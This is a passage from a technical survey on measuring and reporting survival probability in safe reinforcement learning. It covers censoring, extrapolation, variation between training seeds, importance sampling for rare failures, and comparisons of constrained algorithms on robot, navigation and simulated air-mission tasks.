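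The method assumes that the stopped episodes were as likely to fail as the ones that continued. If an operator stops a robot because it has begun to wobble, the survival estimate will be too high. A robot that has reached its goal and switched itself off can no longer fail, so its episode counts as a success rather than a censored one.

Safe-CRL counts stopped episodes as successes when it learns to predict survival. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not correct for censoring, and they leave a correction to future work.

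Their test results include a "survival time", the average number of steps before a failure or the 1,000-step limit. This is a restricted mean survival time, the area under the survival curve up to the limit, and it is about 794 steps for the ten episodes above. It can be much shorter than the mean time to failure, and it doesn't determine the survival probability. For example, Safe-CRL's four-legged robot had a survival time of 788 steps on a course with pitfalls. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps would be 0 if every episode failed at step 788, but 0.79 if 78.8% of episodes reached the limit and the rest failed immediately.

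### Why short tests don't predict long ones

Suppose 10% of starting states have a hazard of 0.01 per step and the rest have none. Survival over $T$ steps is then $0.9+0.1\times0.99^T$. By step 1,000, almost every episode with a dangerous start has failed, and survival is about 0.90. It is still about 0.90 at step 10,000, because only the safe episodes are left. Someone who saw only the first 1,000 steps and assumed a constant hazard would predict survival over 10,000 steps to be $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

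Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent had to turn down a small reward for 20 steps to get a larger one. About 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the start, and 17.6% had taken it by the end. A constant hazard of 6.2% per step would have left only 28% of agents at step 20, but 82% lasted that long. To allow for such changes, Bogdanov and colleagues fit a model with a separate baseline hazard for each step:

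$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i^\top\beta.$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hazard for agent $i$ at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ sets the baseline for that step, and $X_i^\top\beta$ adds the effects of the model and the test conditions. This hazard model can describe any pattern of hazard within the 20 steps, but it has no baseline for later steps.

Extrapolating from short episodes can also overestimate survival. If a robot's motors overheat after 20 minutes, it can pass any number of 10-second tests. Even with a constant hazard, a small risk per episode adds up. The lunar test allows a failure rate of up to 0.06% per 10 seconds, which would be 19% per hour.

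Repeating the same few starting states doesn't help either. Suppose a tester picks ten starting states at random from the mixture above and runs 100 episodes from each. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is dangerous, in which case all 1,000 episodes would end without failure. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, although it is about 10%. The rule applies only to independent episodes, so each episode should start from a newly drawn state.

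### Differences between training runs

A binomial interval applies to only one trained policy. Retraining with a different random seed, which determines the random choices in training, can produce a policy with a very different survival probability.

Suppose five training runs produce policies with survival probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, each measured over 1,000 episodes. Pooling the episodes gives an average of 0.892 with a standard error of 0.004. But the standard error calculated from the five per-run results is 0.098, more than 20 times as large. The second figure is the one that matters to anyone who plans to run the training method again. Even if ten runs all produced good policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that produce a bad one would be 26%.

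Anyone deploying one policy needs only that policy's interval, unless they chose it for its score on the same test. In that case the score tends to be too high. If ten policies all have a true survival probability of 0.95 and each runs for 100 episodes, the best score will be about 0.98 on average. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes removes this bias.

### Survival during training and after it

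Failures during training matter when a robot learns in the real world, where each fall can break something, but they don't measure how safe the finished policy is.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) report falls during training separately from falls in testing. During training, a recovery controller takes over whenever the simulated robot leaves a designated safe region, and they count every fall. They then freeze the final policy and test it with the recovery controller switched off. On one four-legged robot, the frozen policies from ten training runs had 90 falls on average, with a standard deviation of 72. This test measures the policy alone, but Daneshmand and colleagues expect the controller to stay active in use, so the survival of the policy and controller together matters as well.

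They also compare how many falls an agent needs before it first reaches a target reward. If a training run never reaches the target, its fall count is only a lower bound, so they treat the run as censored.

A failure count also depends on when counting begins. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) report at most one failure per training run on a task where a cart balances a pole. Their count excludes the initial 30,000 steps of data, which they collected without safety constraints.

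### Learned bounds on time to failure

A critic can also predict how long a policy will last. Eisele and colleagues train one to predict the return when each safe step earns a reward of 1 and a failure ends the episode with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An episode that fails after $T$ safe steps has a return of $(1-2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If $Q$ is the expected return, then by Jensen's inequality

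$$\mathbb{E}[T]\;\ge\;\log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, $Q$ lies between $-100$ and 100. A value of 50 implies a mean time to failure of at least 138 steps, 99 implies at least 527, and 99.9 implies at least 756. Small errors in the critic therefore change this bound most for the safest policies.

$Q$ also gives a lower bound on survival probability. The fraction inside the logarithm equals $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, the discounted risk. In every episode that fails within $H$ steps, $\gamma^T$ is at least $\gamma^H$, so the probability of failing within $H$ steps is at most the fraction divided by $\gamma^H$. With $Q=99.9$, the probability of surviving 100 steps is at least 0.9986, but the bound gives no guarantee over 1,000 steps.

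Both bounds require the exact value of $Q$, but a trained critic only estimates it. Eisele and colleagues also train the critic inside a learned model of the environment, where "failure" includes entering a region in which the model is unreliable. The resulting estimate can guide training, but it can't replace test episodes in the real environment.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used fewer than 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. The typical trained policy fell once every 110,000 episodes, so a random test of 300,000 episodes would have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

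They instead trained a network to predict which starting positions lead to a fall. The final policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, whose failures had been recorded during training. To find a failure, the search draws many random starting positions and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a failure this way took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

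A test that favours dangerous starts will overstate the failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. The standard correction is importance sampling:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often its starting state normally occurs, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the test uses it.

Suppose episodes from 1% of starting states have a 10% chance of failure, and episodes from the rest never fail. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random episodes would contain about one failure. If half of the 1,000 episodes instead start from the difficult states, about 50 will fail. Each failure is weighted by $0.01/0.5=0.02$ to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is $50\times0.02/1000$, or 0.1%. Random testing would need about 50 times as many episodes for the same precision.

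Uesato and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage over random testing when estimating the humanoid's failure rate than when finding a single failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, their method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. Estimating the rate is harder because it requires sampling every kind of failure, whereas one dangerous start is enough to find a single failure. If the network fails to predict one kind, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also relies on the final policy failing in similar ways to the weaker ones.

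Mixing in ordinary tests limits the effect of a poor prediction. If 10% of test episodes come from the normal distribution of starting states, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability over a whole set of starting states. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar method for language models that rarely make mistakes, repeatedly shifting the tests towards the kinds of question that produce errors and then reweighting the results. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) applies importance sampling to a generative model of environments and their outcomes. It proves that favouring high-scoring cases makes failures more common in the test if failures tend to score higher than successes.

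None of this ensures that the search finds every kind of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. An adaptive sampling method tended to miss the third region, which biased its estimate. Sampling from a heavier-tailed distribution, which tries unusual cases more often, made the region easier to find.

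Reweighting can also make a set of trials much less informative than the same number of equally weighted ones. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a learned risk score to choose both training and test conditions. In simulation, their four-legged robot initially failed in 3.58 out of 10,000 episodes, so random testing would take about 2,800 episodes per failure. They also tested a real robot arm on moving a banana from one place to another. Over 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7% with their method. But the weights were so uneven that they put the effective sample size at 12.44, which means the trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Even 12 ordinary trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

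### What to report

Readers need seven details to interpret a survival figure or compare it with another. For the lunar-robot test, they are as follows.

| Detail | Lunar-robot test |
|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 seconds, or 500 steps |
| Definition of a violation | Tilt above 90 degrees, contact force above 1 newton on any part but the feet, or foot impact above 150 newtons |
| Termination rule | Every episode runs to the time limit, even after a violation |
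| Starting states | Easy rough terrain in simulated lunar gravity, with random target positions for the arm |
| Test episodes | 5,000, with no failures |
| Training seeds | One trained policy |
| Interval | Survival of at least 0.9994 (one-sided, 95% confidence) |

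## Return and survival across algorithms

An agent can often raise its survival probability by attempting less, so that probability is hard to judge without the agent's return. Some experiments run trained policies, measure their return and count the episodes without a violation. Others measure how long episodes last, how often a robot falls during training or how much cost it incurs. These figures limit the range of possible survival probabilities but don't give an exact value.

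### Tests that count safe episodes

Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a 10-by-10 square with five obstacles. They compared an objective that added a safety bonus to the return for each safe step with one that added it only for a whole episode without a collision. For each objective, they trained policies with several bonus sizes and tested them over 500 episodes of 20 steps, starting from random safe positions. The return was the negative squared distance to the goal, averaged over the steps.

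At the same share of safe episodes, the policies trained for whole-episode survival generally earned a higher return. This also held in a second room with one large obstacle and 100-step episodes. Because the bonus varied, the test compared two whole trade-off curves, so neither objective could look better just because its bonus happened to favour return. The results appear only in scatter plots, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

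Part of the advantage could come from failed episodes, since these also count towards the average return. The policies choose actions from the robot's position alone, so they can't respond to a first collision by taking more risks. But they can learn to cut through an obstacle from certain starting points, and the whole-episode bonus penalises a long crossing no more than a short one.

In a second experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad and keep its speed below a limit throughout. A crash below the speed limit lowered the return but did not count as a violation. The target survival probability was 0.95. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and ran 200 test episodes per policy.

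| Training method | Episodes within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| Return only | 84.3% |
| Limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| Survival, using the outcome of each whole episode | 93.3% |
| Survival, using a critic's prediction | 95.3% |

The version with a critic met the target on average, with a return close to that of the unconstrained policies. The cumulative-cost policies had about the same return as the first survival version but exceeded the speed limit more often.

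This gap may reflect both the choice of constraint and how well each algorithm enforced its own. The cumulative constraint in the paper's theory is strict enough to guarantee 95% survival, so if the experiment used the same constraint, policies that averaged 89% survival can't all have satisfied it.

The third experiment used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with ten trained policies per method and five evaluations of each policy. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

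| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 80.6% ± 14.0 | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 79.9% ± 39.9 |
| Cumulative cost | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89.4% ± 14.4 | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89.4% ± 29.8 |
| Survival | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94.3% ± 5.3 | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99.1% ± 2.0 |

These safety scores may not be survival probabilities. If each evaluation were one episode, there would be 50 episodes per method, and the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%. A score of 94.3% doesn't fit, so either each evaluation covered several episodes or the score is the share of safe time steps, which can be far higher than the survival probability.

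On CarGoal1, an average of 79.88 with a standard deviation of 39.94 is exactly what ten policies would produce if two scored 0 and eight scored 99.85. The figures for cumulative cost fit one policy at 0 and nine at about 99.3. The difference in safety between methods on this task could therefore be due to one or two failed training runs. Survival training has a clearer advantage in return on CarGoal1. On PointGoal1, the two constrained methods' returns differ by much less than the variation between policies.

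### Longer episodes and weaker signals

Chen and Paternain ran a similar comparison on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated safety tests, and strict survival did much worse. A ball or a car had to run down a corridor, drive in a circle or reach a series of goals without breaking a safety rule. Episodes had a horizon of 200 steps, and the survival target was again 0.95.

One study used a safety bonus with a window of the last six states, and compared it with a bonus for each safe step and a single bonus at the end of a fully safe episode. Each cell in the table below gives the return, then the share of safe episodes.

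| Task | No safety bonus | Each safe step | Last six states safe | Whole episode safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1,336 / 0.00 | 374 / 0.60 | 380 / 0.87 | 3 / 0.61 |
| CarRun | 516 / 0.00 | 241 / 0.56 | 230 / 0.88 | 71 / 0.87 |
| BallCircle | 204 / 0.17 | 103 / 0.63 | 143 / 0.84 | 18 / 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 86 / 0.55 | 55 / 0.75 | 64 / 0.82 | 27 / 0.96 |
| BallReach | 6.3 / 0.32 | 0.9 / 0.66 | 1.5 / 0.80 | −0.7 / 0.76 |
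| CarReach | 4.5 / 0.71 | 1.2 / 0.89 | 1.7 / 0.88 | 0.0 / 0.97 |

Training for whole-episode survival gave the lowest return on every task. On BallRun, the agent lost nearly all of its return and still failed in 39% of episodes. The survival constraint itself can't be the cause, because any policy that meets the stricter average constraint also meets the survival constraint, so the highest possible return under the survival constraint is at least as high. The cause is probably the noisy learning signal from a single bonus at the end of 200 steps.

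The six-state bonus improved both return and survival over the per-step bonus on four tasks. Chen and Paternain write that it also improved both on the other two, but in their table return is slightly lower on CarRun and survival is slightly lower on CarReach. The CarRun result is still a good tradeoff, since survival rose from 0.56 to 0.88 while return fell by about 4%.

None of the six-state policies reached the target survival probability of 0.95. Only whole-episode training did, on CarCircle and CarReach, at a much lower return. On CarCircle, the six-state policy earned more than twice the return of whole-episode training, but it is usable only if the designer can accept a survival probability of 0.82.

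The figures are running averages from the end of training, not results from testing a frozen policy. The published error ranges cover only the fluctuation in the last 100 of these averages, which are computed from heavily overlapping data, so the ranges don't measure how much the results of another training run might differ.

### Learned policies against computed ones

A learned policy may have a low return because satisfying the constraint limits the achievable return, or because the algorithm missed a better policy. Schmid and colleagues (2026) could separate these explanations because their navigation problem was small enough to solve with dynamic programming. They also solved it with soft actor-critic under the same objective, which counts operating cost only in successful runs.

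The learning agent first trained for a high success rate from random starting points, then from the true starting point. Finally, the algorithm adjusted the reward for success until about 60% of runs reached the target safely. The table compares the two solutions over 1,000 simulated runs each. The success rates are calculated from the published average costs for all runs, for successful runs and for failed runs.

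| Environment | Success, computed | Success, learned | Cost of successful runs, computed | Cost of successful runs, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.61 | 0.63 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.61 | 0.64 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Zigzag | 0.57 | 0.63 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Balls | 0.62 | 0.66 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The learned policies had 14% to 32% higher costs in three environments. In the one with a narrow slit, the agent always took the long way round. Schmid and colleagues suggest that their training sequence is the cause, because it starts from a very safe policy and then relaxes it, so the agent can get stuck on a cautious route. The learned policies also succeeded slightly more often, so some of the extra cost may come from safer behavior.

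In those three environments, the learned policies' successful runs had costs at least as high as those of the policies computed under the standard survival constraint, so imperfect learning cancelled the whole benefit of the better objective. The exception was the simplest environment, where the learned policy did better than the computed one. This is possible because dynamic programming used a coarse grid and only 50 sampled actions, so its solution is optimal for the approximation but not necessarily for the original problem.

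Learning took between 91 and 132 minutes per environment, while dynamic programming took less than two minutes for each value of the success reward. Dynamic programming would lose that advantage in larger problems, since its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Safety by standing down

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, tested seven algorithms that plan simulated air strikes. In each episode, the policy makes a single decision, picking one of 8,640 plans, including plans to stand down, and a wargame simulator plays out the mission. A mission has a cost of 1 if it loses too many crewed aircraft, leaves one short of fuel or enters closed airspace, and 0 otherwise.

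With this cost, the limit of 0.05 is the same as a survival constraint of 0.95, so this is a useful test of the algorithms themselves.

Bagci and colleagues used each algorithm to train three policies on 8,000 missions spread over five scenarios, then tested every policy on 200 new missions per scenario. They tested each policy's recommended plan, which is the one it gives the highest probability, and separately tested plans drawn at random from the policy. All columns of the table except the last are for recommended plans. A deferred mission is one that stood down or never passed the point where it could turn back.

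| Algorithm | Reward | Missions deferred | Violations | Violations in the worst case | Violations, sampled plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.686 | 0% | 44.2% | 100% | 42.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.581 | 27% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, closed routes removed | 0.570 | 20% | 6.8% | 76.5% | 7.9% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 47% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 55% | 1.7% | 17.0% | 5.1% |
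| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FOCOPS, like CPO and the Lagrangian methods, limits the average cost over all scenarios. HardNet-PPO, the method Bagci and colleagues propose, trains five networks to predict each plan's risk. Apart from some rationed exploration during training, it allows only plans that all five rate as safe enough. A seventh algorithm, ASCPO, barely learned and deferred 95% of its missions, but it would look excellent if judged only by the 0.8% violation rate of its recommended plans.

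Two scenarios were much harder than the rest. For these, the four algorithms that limit average cost produced 24 recommendations, one for each trained policy in each scenario. In 19 of them, the aircraft did not carry out the attack in most missions. Of the other five, two were safe and effective, two often lost aircraft, and one carried out the attack but destroyed nothing.

Safe and effective plans existed in both scenarios. Unconstrained PPO found such a plan in three of its six attempts, but in the other three its plan broke a constraint in nearly every mission. The constrained algorithms mostly stood down because they failed to find a good plan. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan fails in at most 5% of missions takes 59 missions without a failure, and an agent that avoids every risky option may never gather that evidence.

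In the ten of 15 cases where HardNet-PPO found an effective plan, its reward averaged 0.690, against 0.692 for unconstrained PPO. Nearly all of its overall shortfall in reward came from the other five, so with more training, survival might require giving up much less reward. Half of the training runs with an average cost limit were still above that limit when they ended, so the results apply only to a budget of 8,000 missions.

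Some dangerous policies also had acceptable overall violation rates. One CPO policy violated a constraint in 3.4% of its test missions, within the 5% limit, but all of these violations came from one scenario, where the rate was 17%. A survival constraint that averages over starting conditions allows this, so anyone who needs 95% survival in every scenario has to test each one separately.

A policy's survival can also depend on whether the test uses its most probable action or samples from it. PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate rose from 0.4% to 5.8% when plans were sampled, and to 31.5% in the worst case. HardNet-PPO's rate hardly changed, because every plan it could sample had passed the same risk check. At test time, HardNet-PPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS only when plans were sampled.

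HardNet-PPO was also the safest constrained method during training, with at most 332 violations in 8,000 missions. The other constrained algorithms had at least 533, and unconstrained PPO had at least 2,760.

### Staying alive after reaching the goal

Li and colleagues tested Safe-CRL, their correction to contrastive goal-reaching, on 12 simulated tasks in which a failure ends the episode. They compared it with the uncorrected method, using actor and critic networks of the same size. They trained five policies per method on each task and averaged three measures over 128 parallel test environments: survival time up to the 1,000-step limit, steps spent in the goal region ("time at goal"), and the share of episodes that reach the goal at least once ("goal coverage").

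Half of the tasks appear below, with the baseline result first and the Safe-CRL result second. Ant is a four-legged robot, and in "pitfall" tasks the episode ends if the agent enters certain areas.

| Task | Survival time | Time at goal | Goal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 555 → 632 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 82% → 83% |
| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 587 → 796 | 391 → 413 | 58% → 54% |
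| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 130 → 374 | 0.6 → 200 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

Survival time and time at goal rose on all 12 tasks. Goal coverage rose on seven and fell on the other five, all Ant tasks. On Ant Goal, the corrected policies reached the goal in slightly fewer episodes than the baseline, but when they did, they stayed there for about 840 steps, compared with about 320. The baseline often arrived too fast and fell soon afterwards.

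Whether Safe-CRL sacrificed performance therefore depends on the task. On Ant Goal, the baseline would be slightly better for a delivery robot that needs to touch the goal only once, but Safe-CRL would be much better for one that has to stay upright at its destination. There is no such tradeoff on any of the four humanoid tasks, because a robot that falls less also reaches the goal more often.

These survival times give only upper bounds on the probability of completing all 1,000 steps, so the gain in survival probability is unknown. On Ant Goal, the bounds are 42% for the baseline and 91% for Safe-CRL.

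The size of the benefit also depends on what happens after the robot reaches a goal. In Point Goal and Car Goal, a new goal normally appears, so the robot has to keep moving among the hazards. With this setup, Safe-CRL survived 14% longer than the baseline in Point Goal and 18% longer in Car Goal. When the goal stayed in place, the advantage shrank to 5% and 2%.

Li and colleagues made the walking tasks more dangerous than usual by reducing friction and weakening some of the humanoid's joints. Both methods faced the same conditions, so the comparison is fair, but the gains may be smaller for a robot that rarely falls. They did not test any algorithm with an explicit safety constraint, so their results don't show whether Safe-CRL performs better or worse than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

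### Falls with a recovery controller

In SafeExplorer, by Daneshmand and colleagues, the main policy also learns from episodes in which the recovery controller took over, with a correction for the actions the controller chose instead of the policy. In simulations with ten training runs per robot, standard PPO had 255 times as many falls during training as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. SafeExplorer's final reward was at least as high as PPO's.

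On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall, so the robot survived 91.3% of them. Survival per episode can be much lower than this per-intervention rate. If interventions were independent, an episode with eight of them would have a 48% chance of ending without a fall.

Standard PPO had no recovery controller, so the large reductions in falls reflect the controller as well as the learning method. These reductions also depend on already having a working controller. A comparison with the correction switched off is more informative about the learning method. On Ant, the full method reached the required reward in all ten runs, and the version without the correction reached it in two. The five other methods in the main comparison never reached it.

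Survival and return improved together here, as they did on the humanoid tasks with Safe-CRL. In both cases a fall ends the episode or interrupts the task, so avoiding falls gives the agent more chances to earn reward.

### What cost tables imply

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues compared their survival-based algorithms with others on Safety-Gymnasium, but reported return and cost instead of the share of safe episodes. Four of their results illustrate how much we can learn from the cost. MPO ignores costs, C-TRPO is a trust-region method with a cost limit, and AS-SAC is one of their own algorithms.

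| Task | Algorithm | Return | Cost | Implied survival over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | MPO | 8,654 | 979 | at most 0.021 |
| HalfCheetah | AS-SAC | 2,608 | 0.2 | at least 0.8 |
| Ant | C-TRPO | 1,634 | 22.3 | 0 to 0.978 |
| Ant | AS-SAC | 2,779 | 0.4 | at least 0.6 |

The bounds in the last column follow from the inequalities between violation steps and survival, assuming that each cost is a plain average over episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each violation step. Other kinds of average would not support these bounds. An interquartile mean, for example, leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it could be 0.2 even if a fifth of the policies failed in every episode.

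If the assumption holds, AS-SAC survives far more often than MPO on HalfCheetah, but its return is 70% lower. Much of the lost return is unavailable to any safe policy, because the task rewards the robot for running fast while the constraint limits its speed. Comparing AS-SAC's return with the highest return possible below the speed limit would therefore measure its efficiency better than the 70% loss does.

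On Ant, AS-SAC has a higher return and a lower cost than C-TRPO. It probably survives more often too, but we can't confirm this from the table. If C-TRPO's violations were concentrated in a few episodes, it could survive 97% of the time, while AS-SAC could fail in up to 40% of episodes if each had one violation step. C-TRPO's cost is also within the usual limit of 25, so a test with a limit of 0.4 would be a fairer comparison.

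On CarButton, a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons, results had either high cost or almost no return, with no comparable middle ground. As in the air missions, low cost on such a task may mean only that the agent has stopped attempting the task.

Training for survival alone doesn't necessarily increase survival. It didn't increase soft survival for the simulated walker with 22 muscles, perhaps because the walker's normal reward already encourages survival and differs from the survival objective only by also penalising effort.

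### Where the results agree and where they can't be ranked

The clearest pattern across these experiments is that the relation between survival and return depends on whether the agent can keep collecting reward after a violation. If a failure ends the episode or prevents the agent from finishing its task, better survival often comes with a higher return, as it did for Safe-CRL and SafeExplorer. Otherwise, better survival usually comes with a lower return, and the loss varies widely even for one algorithm. On the six tasks with ball and car robots, the six-state bonus kept between 23% and 74% of the unconstrained return, with survival between 0.80 and 0.88.

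Such percentages also depend on where the reward scale starts. In the air missions, HardNet-PPO earned 84% of unconstrained PPO's reward, but standing down every time would have earned 50%. Measured from that baseline, HardNet-PPO kept about 68% of what unconstrained PPO gained by flying.

Constrained agents also often lose return because they fail to find a good safe policy, even when one exists. The best evidence comes from the air missions and the navigation problem with a slit, where the constrained agents were too cautious and other methods found better solutions. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the constrained agents' survival figures were good.

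The results don't support an overall ranking of algorithms. CPO held its cost close to the limit in its original experiments, overshot the limit in the tests by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, and deferred twice as many air missions as PPO-Lagrangian. These studies used different tasks, training budgets and settings, any of which could explain the differences in CPO's results. Survival over 20 navigation steps, survival of one recovery attempt and average cost over 1,000 steps are also different quantities. Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, when the methods share a task and training budget and are tested at the same survival probability.
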